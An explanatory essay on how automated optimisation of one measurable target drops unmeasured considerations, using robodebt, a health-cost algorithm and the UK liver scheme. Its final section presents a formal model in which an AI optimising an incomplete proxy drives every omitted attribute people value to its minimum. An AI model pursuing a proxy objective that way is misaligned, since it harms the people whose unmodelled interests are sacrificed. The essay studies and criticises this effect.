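# How efficient automation removes what cannot be measured from decisions

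## What the problem is and where the idea comes from

Organisations now use computed results to settle many decisions that people used to make case by case, such as whether a benefit claimant owes money or which applicants get an interview. To automate such a decision, an organisation has to state the decision's goal in a form that can be computed. This usually means choosing one thing to count. Relevant reasons that have no number then tend to drop out, along with the people who used to raise them. Sociologists, philosophers and computer scientists have described this effect under several names for about a century. They disagree about whether it comes from calculation itself or from how organisations choose to use it.

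In Australia, for example, officials used to search for overpaid benefits by comparing the income that recipients reported with the income on record at the tax office. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* describes it, staff took the 20,000 most extreme cases, checked by hand whether the mismatch was significant, and looked for confirmation elsewhere before telling anyone that they owed money. The programme that began in 2015, widely known as robodebt, kept the comparison but removed the caseworkers' checks. It treated every mismatch as an overpayment and sent a letter demanding repayment, which the recipient had to prove wrong, in some cases for benefits paid seven years earlier. If the recipient didn't reply, the file passed automatically to an outside debt collector.

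The calculation used average income. Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when she lawfully claims benefits. Her tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation applies that average to the fortnights in which she earned nothing, and so produces a debt she does not owe. A caseworker with her payslips would probably have spotted the error. By 2019 the programme had identified over 734,000 supposed overpayments worth A$2 billion. In 2020 the responsible minister scrapped it and announced refunds of A$721 million for 470,000 wrongly issued debts. A parliamentary committee received evidence of at least two suicides related to the programme.

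### The process in four steps

The general process behind such cases has four steps:

1. The people responsible for a complex problem reduce it to a target quantity: the one measurable thing that their decision process exists to produce, raise or lower. In Australia this was roughly the money recovered, net of the cost of recovering it.
2. They optimise the target quantity, which means searching for the option that scores highest on it.
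3. They remove whatever slows its production, such as a manual check or a conversation with the person concerned.
4. The people who remain stop judging everything else.

An organisation need not go through all four steps. A hospital that tracks waiting times but leaves its doctors free to decide whom to see first has a target quantity but very little of the rest. Robodebt illustrates the first three steps well but is weaker evidence for the last, because outsiders can't easily see a change in what officials notice or feel responsible for. Philosophers have named what may happen to people at each end of the process. C. Thi Nguyen uses "value capture" for when a simplified, usually numerical, version of a value comes to dominate someone's reasoning. Shannon Vallor uses "moral deskilling" for the loss of skill in moral judgement through lack of practice.

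An unmeasured consideration is a reason that bears on a decision but is not represented by a number in the process that makes the decision. The casual worker's payslips were an unmeasured consideration in robodebt, even though they contained exact figures, because the process did not include them. Discretion is a person's authority within a procedure to depart from its standard result. Moral judgement is narrower and means deciding what one ought to do in a particular case, including which considerations count, and taking responsibility for the decision. A caseworker who reads a payslip and drops a false debt is using discretion to get the facts right. If she finds that the debt is real but decides that the agency should not pursue a man who is dying, she is making a moral judgement. Robodebt removed the opportunity for both, and much of the damage came from losing the ordinary fact-checking.

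### What "cannot be measured" can mean

People say that something cannot be measured in three quite different situations, and a remedy that works in one may be useless in another.

Sometimes information is left out of a decision because it costs too much to collect. The only obstacle to using fortnightly earnings, for example, is the labour of collecting them for hundreds of thousands of people, which the Australian government wanted to avoid. More money would fix this kind of omission. Automation can also help by making the data cheaper to collect. If employers reported each pay period electronically, the calculation could use real earnings instead of an average.

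In other cases people can measure what they care about only through a poor proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. MIT Sloan Management Review gives the example of employers who use a poor credit rating to predict poor job performance. Even an accurate rating is a fact about someone's borrowing, so collecting more ratings, or more precise ones, does not make borrowing a better predictor of work. A better proxy would help, as would several imperfect ones that fail in different places, or a person who knows where the proxy goes wrong.

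Other considerations, such as rights, promises, and the hearing an agency owes a person before it takes her money, are not quantities at all. The agency can count the hearings it holds, but raising the count from 900 to 950 does not help a woman who did not get one, because she was owed a hearing of her own. A procedure can try to respect such a claim by setting a floor, a minimum that a decision must meet even if going below it would improve the target quantity. Someone still has to judge whether what the agency gave her, such as a call in which a clerk read out a form and hung up, amounted to a hearing.

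An economist might point out that anything can enter a calculation once someone gives it a weight, but a right works differently once it is weighted. If an agency puts a cost of A$5,000 on each hearing it denies and optimises the total, it will deny a hearing whenever it expects to gain more than A$5,000 by doing so, which is exactly what a right to a hearing was supposed to rule out. The economist could fairly answer that agencies have limited budgets and ration hearings anyway, by making people wait if not by price, so refusing to name a figure leaves the trade-off in place and makes it harder to see. That seems correct about budgets, but it does not show that the weighted version is the same as the right. An organisation that replaces one with the other has changed what it owes people, perhaps without noticing.

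### How the process differs from bias and from gaming

Biased data is one of two better-known problems that are easy to confuse with this one. Records are biased when their errors run in one direction or when they carry past discrimination into new decisions. The remedy is to correct the records or adjust for the bias.

The other is gaming. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The usual explanation is that people change their behaviour to suit the number. For example, a school drills its pupils for a test, and their scores rise but their understanding does not improve.

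The process described here requires neither bad data nor gaming. Suppose a claimant's debt is real, the tax record is accurate, the agency's arithmetic is right and nobody has cheated. Two years earlier, however, an official told her in writing that she didn't need to report the payment in question, and she has since spent it. The agency made her a promise, but its database has no field for promises, so the letter is sent anyway. Neither an audit of the data nor an investigation into gaming would find anything wrong.

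Actual cases are usually mixed. In the robodebt calculation, the annual incomes could be correct and nobody had to manipulate anything for the averaging to go wrong, so that part of the failure was a poor proxy. A better income figure would have prevented a great many false debts, but it would not have changed the decision to make recipients disprove an accusation that no official had looked at. Some writers use Goodhart's law more broadly, for any proxy that stops tracking what it is meant to measure under pressure, whether or not anyone games it. The law then covers part of what optimisation does, but it still concerns measures that go bad, and the claimant with the promise is harmed even though the measure is sound.

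### Calculable rules and their fairness

The case for making decisions calculable is older than computers. The German sociologist Max Weber, who saw both sides of it, wrote in *Economy and Society* (English translation 1968) that a fully developed bureaucracy compares with other kinds of organisation as a machine does with production by hand. He credited it with precision, speed, continuity, less friction and lower costs, which officials achieve by following "calculable rules" and working "without regard for persons". In his account, bureaucracy comes closer to perfection the more completely it excludes love, hatred and all the personal and emotional elements "which escape calculation". Deliberation loses ground, he argued, because committees cause friction and delay as their members compromise between conflicting interests and views, while the market economy requires official business to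 be done as fast as possible.

Weber meant this only partly as a complaint. The historical alternative he had in mind was patrimonial rule, under which officials gave or withheld things as personal favours. Anyone who demands equality before the law, or guarantees against arbitrary treatment, is asking for officials who disregard persons. A clerk who is free to show mercy to a widow is also free to help his cousin. This is a serious objection to treating the caseworker's discretion as an obvious good, and the designers of robodebt made a version of it. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that part of the idea was to make decisions fairer as well as cheaper by removing human judgement and its biases.

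Weber also saw drawbacks. He thought that formal equality did little for people without property, who wanted courts and offices to even out their chances in life, and that popular demands for justice in a particular case would always collide with rule-bound administration. He also noted in brackets that bureaucracy makes it harder to handle each case in the way that suits it best, but said the matter did not belong in the present context. Much of the later literature is about this problem.

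A rule is "calculable" in Weber's sense if someone who knows the rule and the facts can work out the result in advance, which is not quite the same as being numerical. Weber expected "rationally debatable" reasons to support every official act, and he described a hierarchy of offices through which the governed could appeal a decision. A debt notice based on an averaged figure and a presumption of guilt keeps the speed of Weber's bureaucracy but gives a citizen much less to argue with than a reason would.

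### Efficiency as an end

In Weber's account, efficiency is a property of the means, and the purposes come from elsewhere. The French philosopher Jacques Ellul went further in *The Technological Society* (1954), which is about "technique", a term that covers much more than machinery. *Reading the technological society to understand the mechanization of values* (Lindebaum, Moser and colleagues, 2023) reviews the book for management scholars and quotes Ellul's definition of technique as all methods "rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", in whatever part of life people use them. Recruitment procedures and filing systems are both technique in this sense.

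Lindebaum and colleagues call the effect of technique on values the mechanization of values. MIT Sloan Management Review carries a version of the argument for managers, based on the same research. People who apply technique to a problem agree, usually without saying so, that everything relevant must take a measurable and standard form. This favours rational problem-solving as the proper way to behave and efficiency as the proper result. Each success then strengthens the case for applying technique to the next problem. A person handling individual cases could bring in compassion or fairness as needed, but technique makes these values subordinate to efficiency, which people come to pursue for its own sake. Their everyday example is friendship on social media, where the number of likes and follows stands in for a relationship and the difference between a confidant and a gym acquaintance disappears.

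In his later book *The Technological System*, Ellul wrote that technology simplifies part of reality into a rigorous system that performs without fail, and leaves the rest as something people regard as unknown or absurd. The people who run the system therefore see one part of the world that works and another that makes no sense, and they may not realise that their own procedure created the division.

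This account is an interpretation rather than a measurement. Robodebt fits it well, but the account came first and the case serves to illustrate it. The argument also contains a tension. In the abstract reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Reading the Technological Society*, Lindebaum and colleagues credit Ellul with tracing how technique became "an autonomic and agentic force". Yet their advice to managers is practical and fairly hopeful. They recommend distrusting proxies, putting people back at chosen points in the procedure, and testing outcomes against several values, and they judge that such safeguards would very likely have prevented the robodebt scandal. If they are right, technique is much less autonomous than Ellul thought.

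The philosopher Andrew Feenberg stated this doubt in general terms in *Questioning Technology* (1999). Engineers treat devices as essentially functional and aimed at efficiency, which leaves out the social side of their own work. Critics in Ellul's tradition, Feenberg argued, accept the engineers' picture and merely deplore the consequences. He granted that the obsession with efficiency is real and that the design of many devices reflects it, but he denied that it is the essence of technology. If efficiency crowds out other values wherever people use technical methods, the only protection is to use fewer of them. On Feenberg's view, somebody chose the design and could have chosen differently. The Australian evidence supports him, at least modestly, because the older procedure used the same data-matching and averages and still left room for a caseworker.

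### From ignoring a thing to denying it

Weber and Ellul say little about how an individual decision-maker comes to believe that the uncounted part does not matter. The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich briefly described this in a speech to a marketing conference in New York in October 1971. He named it after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, who had tried to run the Vietnam War by statistics, and it is now known as the McNamara fallacy. The first step is to measure whatever is easy to measure, which Yankelovich thought fine as far as it goes. The second is to disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, which he considered misleading. The third is to presume that what is hard to measure is unimportant, which he called blindness. The fourth is to say that it does not exist, which he called suicide. He also said that the strengths of McNamara's method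 deserved the praise they had received, but people who cite the speech tend to omit this.

A story from early 1962 shows how easily something that is hard to measure can be dropped from a decision. McNamara was drawing up a list of metrics for following the war, and Edward Lansdale, an Air Force brigadier general, reportedly told him that it lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled the term in and asked what it meant. Lansdale said that it was the feelings of the ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara rubbed it out and remarked that Lansdale could not measure it. Pollsters can in principle measure a population's feelings, though a survey of villagers in a war zone would be expensive and the answers would be an unreliable proxy for what they felt. So McNamara treated something costly and difficult to measure as if it were nothing. The enemy body count, the best-known metric of that war, later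 became notorious for inflated figures, which is Goodhart's problem, but the villagers' feelings were left off the list without anyone inflating a figure.

Yankelovich's stages take place in a person's thinking and the four-step process in an organisation, so one can happen without the other. A manager may know that a hearing matters and still run a procedure that never includes one. This makes the organisational version harder to fix by persuasion.

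### Whether a computer ought to decide

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought it could be a mistake to worry about what calculation leaves out, as everyone so far has done. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, published in 1976 with the subtitle *From Judgment to Calculation*, he argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can be made to do them well.

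Weizenbaum's fellow computer scientist John McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we could not tell a computer, and answered that there is nothing. Weizenbaum objected to the question itself because it assumes that only missing information prevents a computer from being a judge. Even if engineers supplied every relevant fact and a good weight for each, he thought something would still be missing, because someone has to take responsibility for judging another person, and do so from an understanding of human life that a machine does not share.

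This moves the argument from what can be measured to who may decide, which is why the definition of moral judgement above includes answering for the decision. If a computer's decisions turn out to be more accurate or more merciful than a judge's, the people who come before the judge are worse off because a human decides their cases, and Weizenbaum's principle alone gives them no reason to accept that. The principle is most persuasive for decisions such as sentencing, where a large part of what the person affected wants is someone who must answer to them, and least persuasive for tasks such as reading an X-ray.

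The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) shows a similar concern with responsibility. The encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers in the industrial age. In passages that the National Catholic Reporter quotes, Leo XIV criticises a "technocratic paradigm" in which efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions, a criticism close to Ellul's. He says technology then becomes "the standard by which everything is judged" and starts to settle "what matters and what can be discarded".

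Leo's examples are closer to the caseworker's work. He warns against leaving decisions about employment, credit and access to public services entirely to automated systems. Quoting his predecessor Francis, he says that such systems do not know compassion, mercy or forgiveness, or the hope that people are able to change. A prediction from someone's record can include how often similar people have changed. But hope is an attitude that another person takes towards her, and it can be reasonable even when few similar people have changed.

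Leo bases his argument on Catholic social doctrine, above all the dignity of the person, and readers who do not share that basis will want other arguments. But in the dispute between Ellul and Feenberg he is closer to Feenberg, and his reason does not depend on theology. He holds that people must examine how a system is designed as well as how they use it, because a system that excludes people "without the possibility of appeal" has bad criteria built into it from the start. He also asks for independent oversight and, at times, slower adoption of AI. Robodebt suggests that the possibility of appeal is not a strict enough test. Its recipients could appeal, but they had to use old payslips to contest a debt the government had already presumed, and they faced a debt collector if they did not answer the letter.

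## How a complex problem is reduced to one quantity

Mathematical optimisation has a standard way of setting up a decision for a computer. The designer lists the options, defines a function *f* that scores each option *x*, and states any constraints an option must meet. Specialists call *f* the objective function, and its value is the target quantity.

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, looked for the value judgements in each step of this procedure. Mathematics is used to find the best option only after somebody has set up the problem and chosen an objective, and an "optimal" decision is optimal only for that objective. If a designer changes "maximise" to "minimise" and nothing else, the worst option becomes the optimal one. A designer who narrows the options enough and picks a suitable objective can make any decision come out as optimal,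 including one that management has already taken.

### The choices a designer makes

Suppose a city wants a computer to plan its bus network. The planners have to decide what the computer can change. If it can move routes and change timetables but has to take the fare as given, the plan cannot include free travel for unemployed people, however much good that would do. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a transport authority that decides how many motorway lanes to reserve for shared cars and only afterwards sets the toll, although each decision changes the effect of the other. They also note that a model for setting a regulatory fine may contain only a dollar amount, which leaves out the deliberation officials normally go through to reach one.

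The planners also choose whose interests count. If the objective covers only passengers and taxpayers, it leaves out a woman who will have a bus depot under her bedroom window, and better data about passengers will not add her interests to it. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, a company board without a union representative may decide to pay its earnings to investors as dividends, while a board with one might put more into wages.

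The city also has to choose which outcome to maximise. It could hire private transport companies that maximise profit, under a contract that guarantees some service to poor neighbourhoods. Or it could run a public agency that maximises access to transport within a budget. Laufer and colleagues point out that both arrangements take account of access and money but can produce very different networks. The companies have a reason to provide only the access the contract requires, whereas the agency has a reason to keep adding access until its budget runs out.

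No database records "access" directly, so the planners need a proxy. They might use the number of homes within 400 metres of a stop. A home at the top of a long flight of steps then counts the same as one on level ground, so the measure omits the difference that matters most to a wheelchair user. Simplifications like this are often sensible. A delivery company that assumes a fixed fuel consumption for its lorries avoids a lot of measuring and probably loses little.

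The period over which the planners count results matters too. A route to a new housing estate may run almost empty for a year and be the busiest in the city after five years, so planners who score it over one year will cut it. A model that scores each decision once also leaves out the effects of repeating it. Laufer and colleagues cite PredPol, a commercial program that used records of past crime to recommend where police should patrol. Officers who go where the records show crime will record more crime there, so the program will recommend the same places again.

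Finally, the planners may add constraints, such as a minimum of two buses an hour for every district. A plan that gives a poor district four buses an hour is no better in the model than one that gives it two, so if the extra buses cost anything, the computer will choose two. Laufer and colleagues observe that optimal solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints. For example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats in a profitable tower will usually build the minimum.

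Moving a value from the constraints into the objective is not always an improvement. Laufer and colleagues remark that if safety were a car company's only objective, its cars would stay parked. A value that shares the objective with others can be outweighed by them, as the right to a hearing was when the agency priced it at A$5,000. Leaving the value out altogether is riskier still, since researchers have proved that under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete objective strongly enough leaves people worse off than not optimizing at all.

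An outsider cannot tell from the finished model why something is missing. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The model's designer may not have known about the conditions, or may have known and said nothing, but the equations are the same either way. To hold anyone responsible, an investigator needs to know who made each choice and what they knew at the time.

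### Health cost in place of health need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial prediction software to select patients for them. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used. Unlike most outsiders, they had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, as well as data on the patients' later health.

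Cost became the target quantity through two substitutions. A health system wants to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme, but to estimate the benefit it would have to predict how each patient would do with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most. Need has no single measure, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict what each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Insurance claims record costs well, and sick people generally cost more to treat.

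Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their primary-care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The algorithm predicted cost without using race, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

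The gap arises because the health system spends an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list likely causes, including poor transport, demands from jobs and children, low trust in the health system, and the way doctors perceive Black patients. A patient who can't get to the clinic costs her insurer little, so an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will give her a low score.

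To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a list without the health gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People often quote this result as the size of the bias, but it comes from swapping patients in a simulation. A more practical test was to train new algorithms on the hospital's data and change only what they predicted:

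| What the algorithm predicts | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each version does best on the outcome it was trained to predict, and none does badly on the others, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could reasonably have picked any of them. But the share of Black patients is nearly twice as high in the bottom row as in the top row.

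The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This is unusually good evidence that the choice of target matters, because the patients and the training method stayed the same. Cost was a reasonable choice, since saving money was part of the programme's purpose and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The case is also fairly encouraging, because the remedy was to choose a better target. However, a chronic condition enters the record only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so a count of conditions may still miss people who rarely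 see a doctor.

Doctors could correct the scores but seem to have done so only a little. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. The doctors may not have been responsible for all of this result, because enrolment also depended on administrative factors that the researchers could not observe.

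### Five years of benefit from a liver

Until 2018, UK transplant centres received donated livers by geographical zone, and each centre offered them to its patients according to estimated need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the replacement system for adult patients. The agency, which manages organ donation, now matches each liver to patients across the country and tries to place it with the person most likely to benefit. It expected the change to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

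"Benefit" could have been defined in several ways. The scheme's statisticians modelled how long patients survive on the waiting list and how long they survive after a transplant, then simulated allocating livers by each model alone and by both together. Ranking by survival on the list puts the patients in most danger first, even if their transplants will probably fail, while ranking by survival after a transplant puts first those who will do well, even if they could safely have waited. The Transplant Benefit Score that the agency adopted is a patient's expected survival with the transplant minus their expected survival without it, counting only the next five years.

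In a simplified example, a woman of 30 would live for three more years without a liver transplant and 30 with one, while a man of 65 would live for one more year without it and ten with it. Over their whole lives, she would gain 27 years and he would gain nine. But with a five-year limit, each is counted as living five years with the transplant, so she gains two years, he gains four, and the liver goes to him. Real scores use probabilities and many more facts about the patient and the donor. *National liver offering scheme introduced*, a guide from the patient charity PSC Support, lists the patient's age among them. The limit still works against younger patients whenever they can survive longer on the waiting list than older ones.

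The designers counted only the first five years of survival, which undervalued young people's lives without anyone having to decide that a young person's life was worth less. They may have had a good statistical reason, because survival predictions become less reliable further into the future. But a prediction of 30 years that could be wrong by ten is still closer to the truth than counting only five.

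After the scheme began, the allocation of livers did shift from younger patients to older ones. Death rates also evened out across the age range, and short-term mortality on the waiting list fell. Whether this was unfair to the young depends on what allocation should achieve. Someone who thinks every patient deserves an equal chance of surviving the wait could welcome the result, but anyone who wants each liver to add as many years of life as possible has a reason to object. Adding years of life was one of the scheme's stated aims.

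In the health service's own evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that waiting-list mortality fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. They concluded that the scheme was meeting its objectives, and added that continuing monitoring includes investigating any sign of disadvantage to particular patients. These results are good evidence that the scheme does not increase deaths overall. They do not settle the complaint about younger patients, because two years of results cannot show how many years of life a different allocation would have added after the fifth year.

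NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, after discussion in its committees, it set the factor for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though the factor was statistically significant. This shows that people can overrule a formula when they have the authority to change it. The agency was still monitoring the scheme 90 months after its launch, but new estimates improve only the prediction of the first five years.

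### Why organisations rely on the number

The designers of both scores presumably knew that they were simplifying. *Commensuration as a Social Process*, a 1998 article by the American sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, partly explains why decisions tend to follow the number anyway. Commensuration means turning different qualities into amounts of one common thing. A liver patient's diagnosis, age and blood results have no common unit, but their effects on expected survival do, so a computer can rank hundreds of patients. Without some such step, nobody could run a national waiting list consistently. But differences of kind become differences of amount, and anything that does not change the amount becomes irrelevant to the ranking.

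People sometimes refuse to have what they value converted into a common measure. Espeland studied a plan for a dam in Arizona that would have flooded land belonging to the Yavapai, a Native American people. Government analysts could put a value on the land and compare the dam with other plans. Yavapai residents replied that the land was part of who they were and was not for sale at any price, so entering a higher price in the analysis would not have addressed their objection.

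In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials often want numbers because they are politically weak. Experts whom everybody trusts can rely on their own judgement, but those who face hostile rivals, courts or legislators need a procedure whose result does not seem to depend on who applies it. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his main examples was the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed stricter rules for weighing costs and benefits as other agencies and interests challenged its projects.

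If he is right, people may choose a number over a judgement because the number is easier to defend, even when the judgement is better. A surgeon has to explain herself only if she passes over the patient at the top of the list. Having to explain such a choice also helps protect patients from a surgeon's prejudices, so self-protection is not the only reason to want a defensible procedure.

Numbers are also easier to pass on. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) retells Porter's example of the hide, a unit the English once used to measure land. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. This made it a better unit than the acre for a king who wanted to reward his soldiers equally. But only local people could say how much land made a hide, whereas a distant official could administer acres. Large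 organisations tend to prefer measures like the acre because they mean the same to people who know nothing about the place.

### When people adopt the number as their own goal

An organisation can act on a number that its members disagree with. Nguyen examines what happens when they stop disagreeing. In value capture, a person or group with rich, subtle or still-developing values lets a simpler, ready-made version take over, without adapting it to their circumstances. He describes a relative who went on holiday with two friends who owned Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal.

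People can use a number as a guide without undergoing value capture. Someone who wants to feel healthier might count her steps for a few months, ask whether she feels any better, and stop counting if she doesn't. Nguyen contrasts her with an academic who still says he cares about truth and understanding, but who judges every article he writes by its citation count. That number now determines how he applies his values.

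It is hard to say what is wrong with value capture, because people often choose it, as when they buy a Fitbit to push themselves. Nguyen is undecided about whether it violates a person's autonomy and argues instead from its consequences. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he holds that people find good goals by trying them out and noticing how their lives go. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he pursued the standard goal of moving up the difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs he could do with control, and came to love the sport. People who take their values from an institution's number cannot adjust them this way, because they have no say in how a Fitbit counts steps or how a magazine ranks universities.

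In his view, a better metric would not solve the problem. An institution needs numbers that many people can record in the same way and add up across different places, so individuals cannot be free to alter them to suit themselves. This uniformity makes a metric useful to the institution but a poor fit for a particular person's life.

Nguyen relies largely on research by Espeland and Michael Sauder into American law schools. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* ranked them, schools had different missions, such as research, corporate law or serving a local community, and applicants had to think about what they wanted. After the rankings appeared, most applicants tried to get into the "best" school, and many schools gave up missions that did not improve their rank. Nguyen admits that the schools may have been responding to incentives, since a lower rank meant fewer applicants and donations,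 but he thinks many students came to care about rank itself. This is hard to establish, because employers also look at rankings, so a student who chases rank may just want a job. His other example, the United Nations' Human Development Index, is somewhat stronger. The index came with prominent warnings that it was a gross simplification, and governments became intensely concerned with their position although no material reward depended on it, but prestige may have been enough of a reward.

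The argument about tailoring also applies better to some numbers than to others. Nguyen accepts that large common projects, such as cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population, need a shared, precise target, and that the benefits can outweigh the loss of fit. Allocating livers is surely such a project, since patients could not each bring their own definition of benefit. A critic can object to the Fitbit by arguing that no shared rule is needed, but has to argue that the liver score is a bad rule.

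### What a number does to a single choice

Nguyen suggests that people trust numbers partly because numbers are easy to take in and people tend to mistake ease for truth. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested a related idea in 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants. They preregistered every experiment, publishing their plans before they collected the data. Participants typically chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly chose which attribute each participant saw as a number and which as words, symbols or a bar. They otherwise tried to keep the information the same, so that any difference between the groups would come from the format.

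In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and was rated 3 out of 5, and Hotel Luxe cost $400 and was rated 5. Half saw the price as a number and the rating as stars, while the other half saw the rating as a number and the price as cash symbols. Among those who saw the rating as a number, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% of those who saw the price as a number. Chang and colleagues call this tendency to give more weight to numerical information "quantification fixation".

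Another experiment shows more clearly that the format distorts people's choices. Participants decided which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to rise in the company and the other more likely to stay. The researchers described each likelihood in words or as a percentage, and told everyone exactly which percentage each phrase stood for. When both likelihoods were in words, 32.7% chose the engineer more likely to rise, and when both were numbers, 27.9% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share rose to 44.2% when only the likelihood of rising was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the likelihood of staying was.

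The effect remained when money was involved. In a hiring task, participants chose a worker and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker had answered correctly. They saw how the candidates had done in a maths game and in a game about judging angles. The candidate who was better at maths got 66.5% of the choices when the maths score was shown as a number and 54.5% when the angles score was. Maths scores predicted trivia scores better, so participants who saw the angles score as a number earned 6% less. In another task, people decided which of two environmental charities would receive a real dollar. The charity with the better score for finance and accountability got 56.7% of the choices when that score was shown as a number and 41.4% when the score for culture and community was. In a nationally representative American sample, the corresponding shares were 56.0% and 25.9%.

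Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to how easily people can compare numbers such as 75 out of 100 and 25 out of 100. To test this, they asked people to choose between two park projects, one with more benefit to the community and one with more efficiency. With easy numbers, 84.1% chose the more beneficial project when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. When the researchers replaced the scores with awkward equivalents such as 51/68 and 23/92, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the attribute given as a number no longer had an advantage. The effect was also stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, but their actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference.

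Participants did not seem to think an attribute was more important when it was shown as a number. In a choice between restaurants, about the same proportion named cost as the more important attribute whether they saw cost or travel time as a number. Reminding a hiring panel that character counts as much as test scores may therefore not do much to correct the effect if the panel already agrees and still finds the test scores easier to compare.

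These results call for caution because most participants were answering short online surveys for small payments, and many of the choices were hypothetical. Ease of comparison accounted for only part of the effect, and the researchers could not separate how easy the comparison was from how easy it felt. More fundamentally, every attribute in these experiments started as a number, which the researchers then turned into stars, words or bars. An official's promise to a benefit claimant has no such number. It may be even harder to compare than a row of stars, and if so, it would lose out more often.

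The effect could also weaken or reverse. Chang and colleagues suggest that people may find it distasteful to rely on numbers in moral choices or in choosing a romantic partner, and may then give the numbers too little weight. The Yavapai, who stood to lose their land, reacted somewhat like this to the price put on it. But the analysts who compared the plans had no such reason to resist the figures.

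## What optimisation does to whatever the target leaves out

An optimising procedure tends to reduce whatever its target leaves out, whereas a person who overlooks something usually leaves it as it was. Suppose a bus company chooses the timetable that gets the most trips out of each bus. Its drivers currently wait 20 seconds at every stop so that elderly passengers can sit down before the bus moves. The target doesn't include the wait, but on a route with 60 stops it takes 20 minutes, which the company could use for more trips. The timetable with the most trips will therefore have no wait, although nobody decided that elderly passengers should have to stand. The caseworkers' checks in robodebt were in the same position, because they used staff time that could have produced more debt notices.

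### A model in which everything competes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this effect mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world by L attributes that people value, and assume that people's overall benefit, their utility, rises whenever any attribute rises. Every attribute uses some of a shared resource, so once the resource is fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The designer gives a machine a proxy that contains only J of the L attributes (J < L). The machine then changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

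According to their Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lower bound. Suppose instead that one missing attribute were still above its lower bound. Lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which the machine could use to increase an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so it had not reached its highest value and the world had not settled.

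The missing attribute ends at its minimum no matter how much people value it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this minimum may be tolerable. For example, if the law requires drivers to wait ten seconds, the bus company's timetable will include ten seconds.

The model assumes that everything people value is an amount that a designer could in principle add to the objective. This assumption favours calculation, because rights and promises are not amounts. Leaving something out does damage even under this assumption, so the damage does not depend on the thing being impossible to measure.

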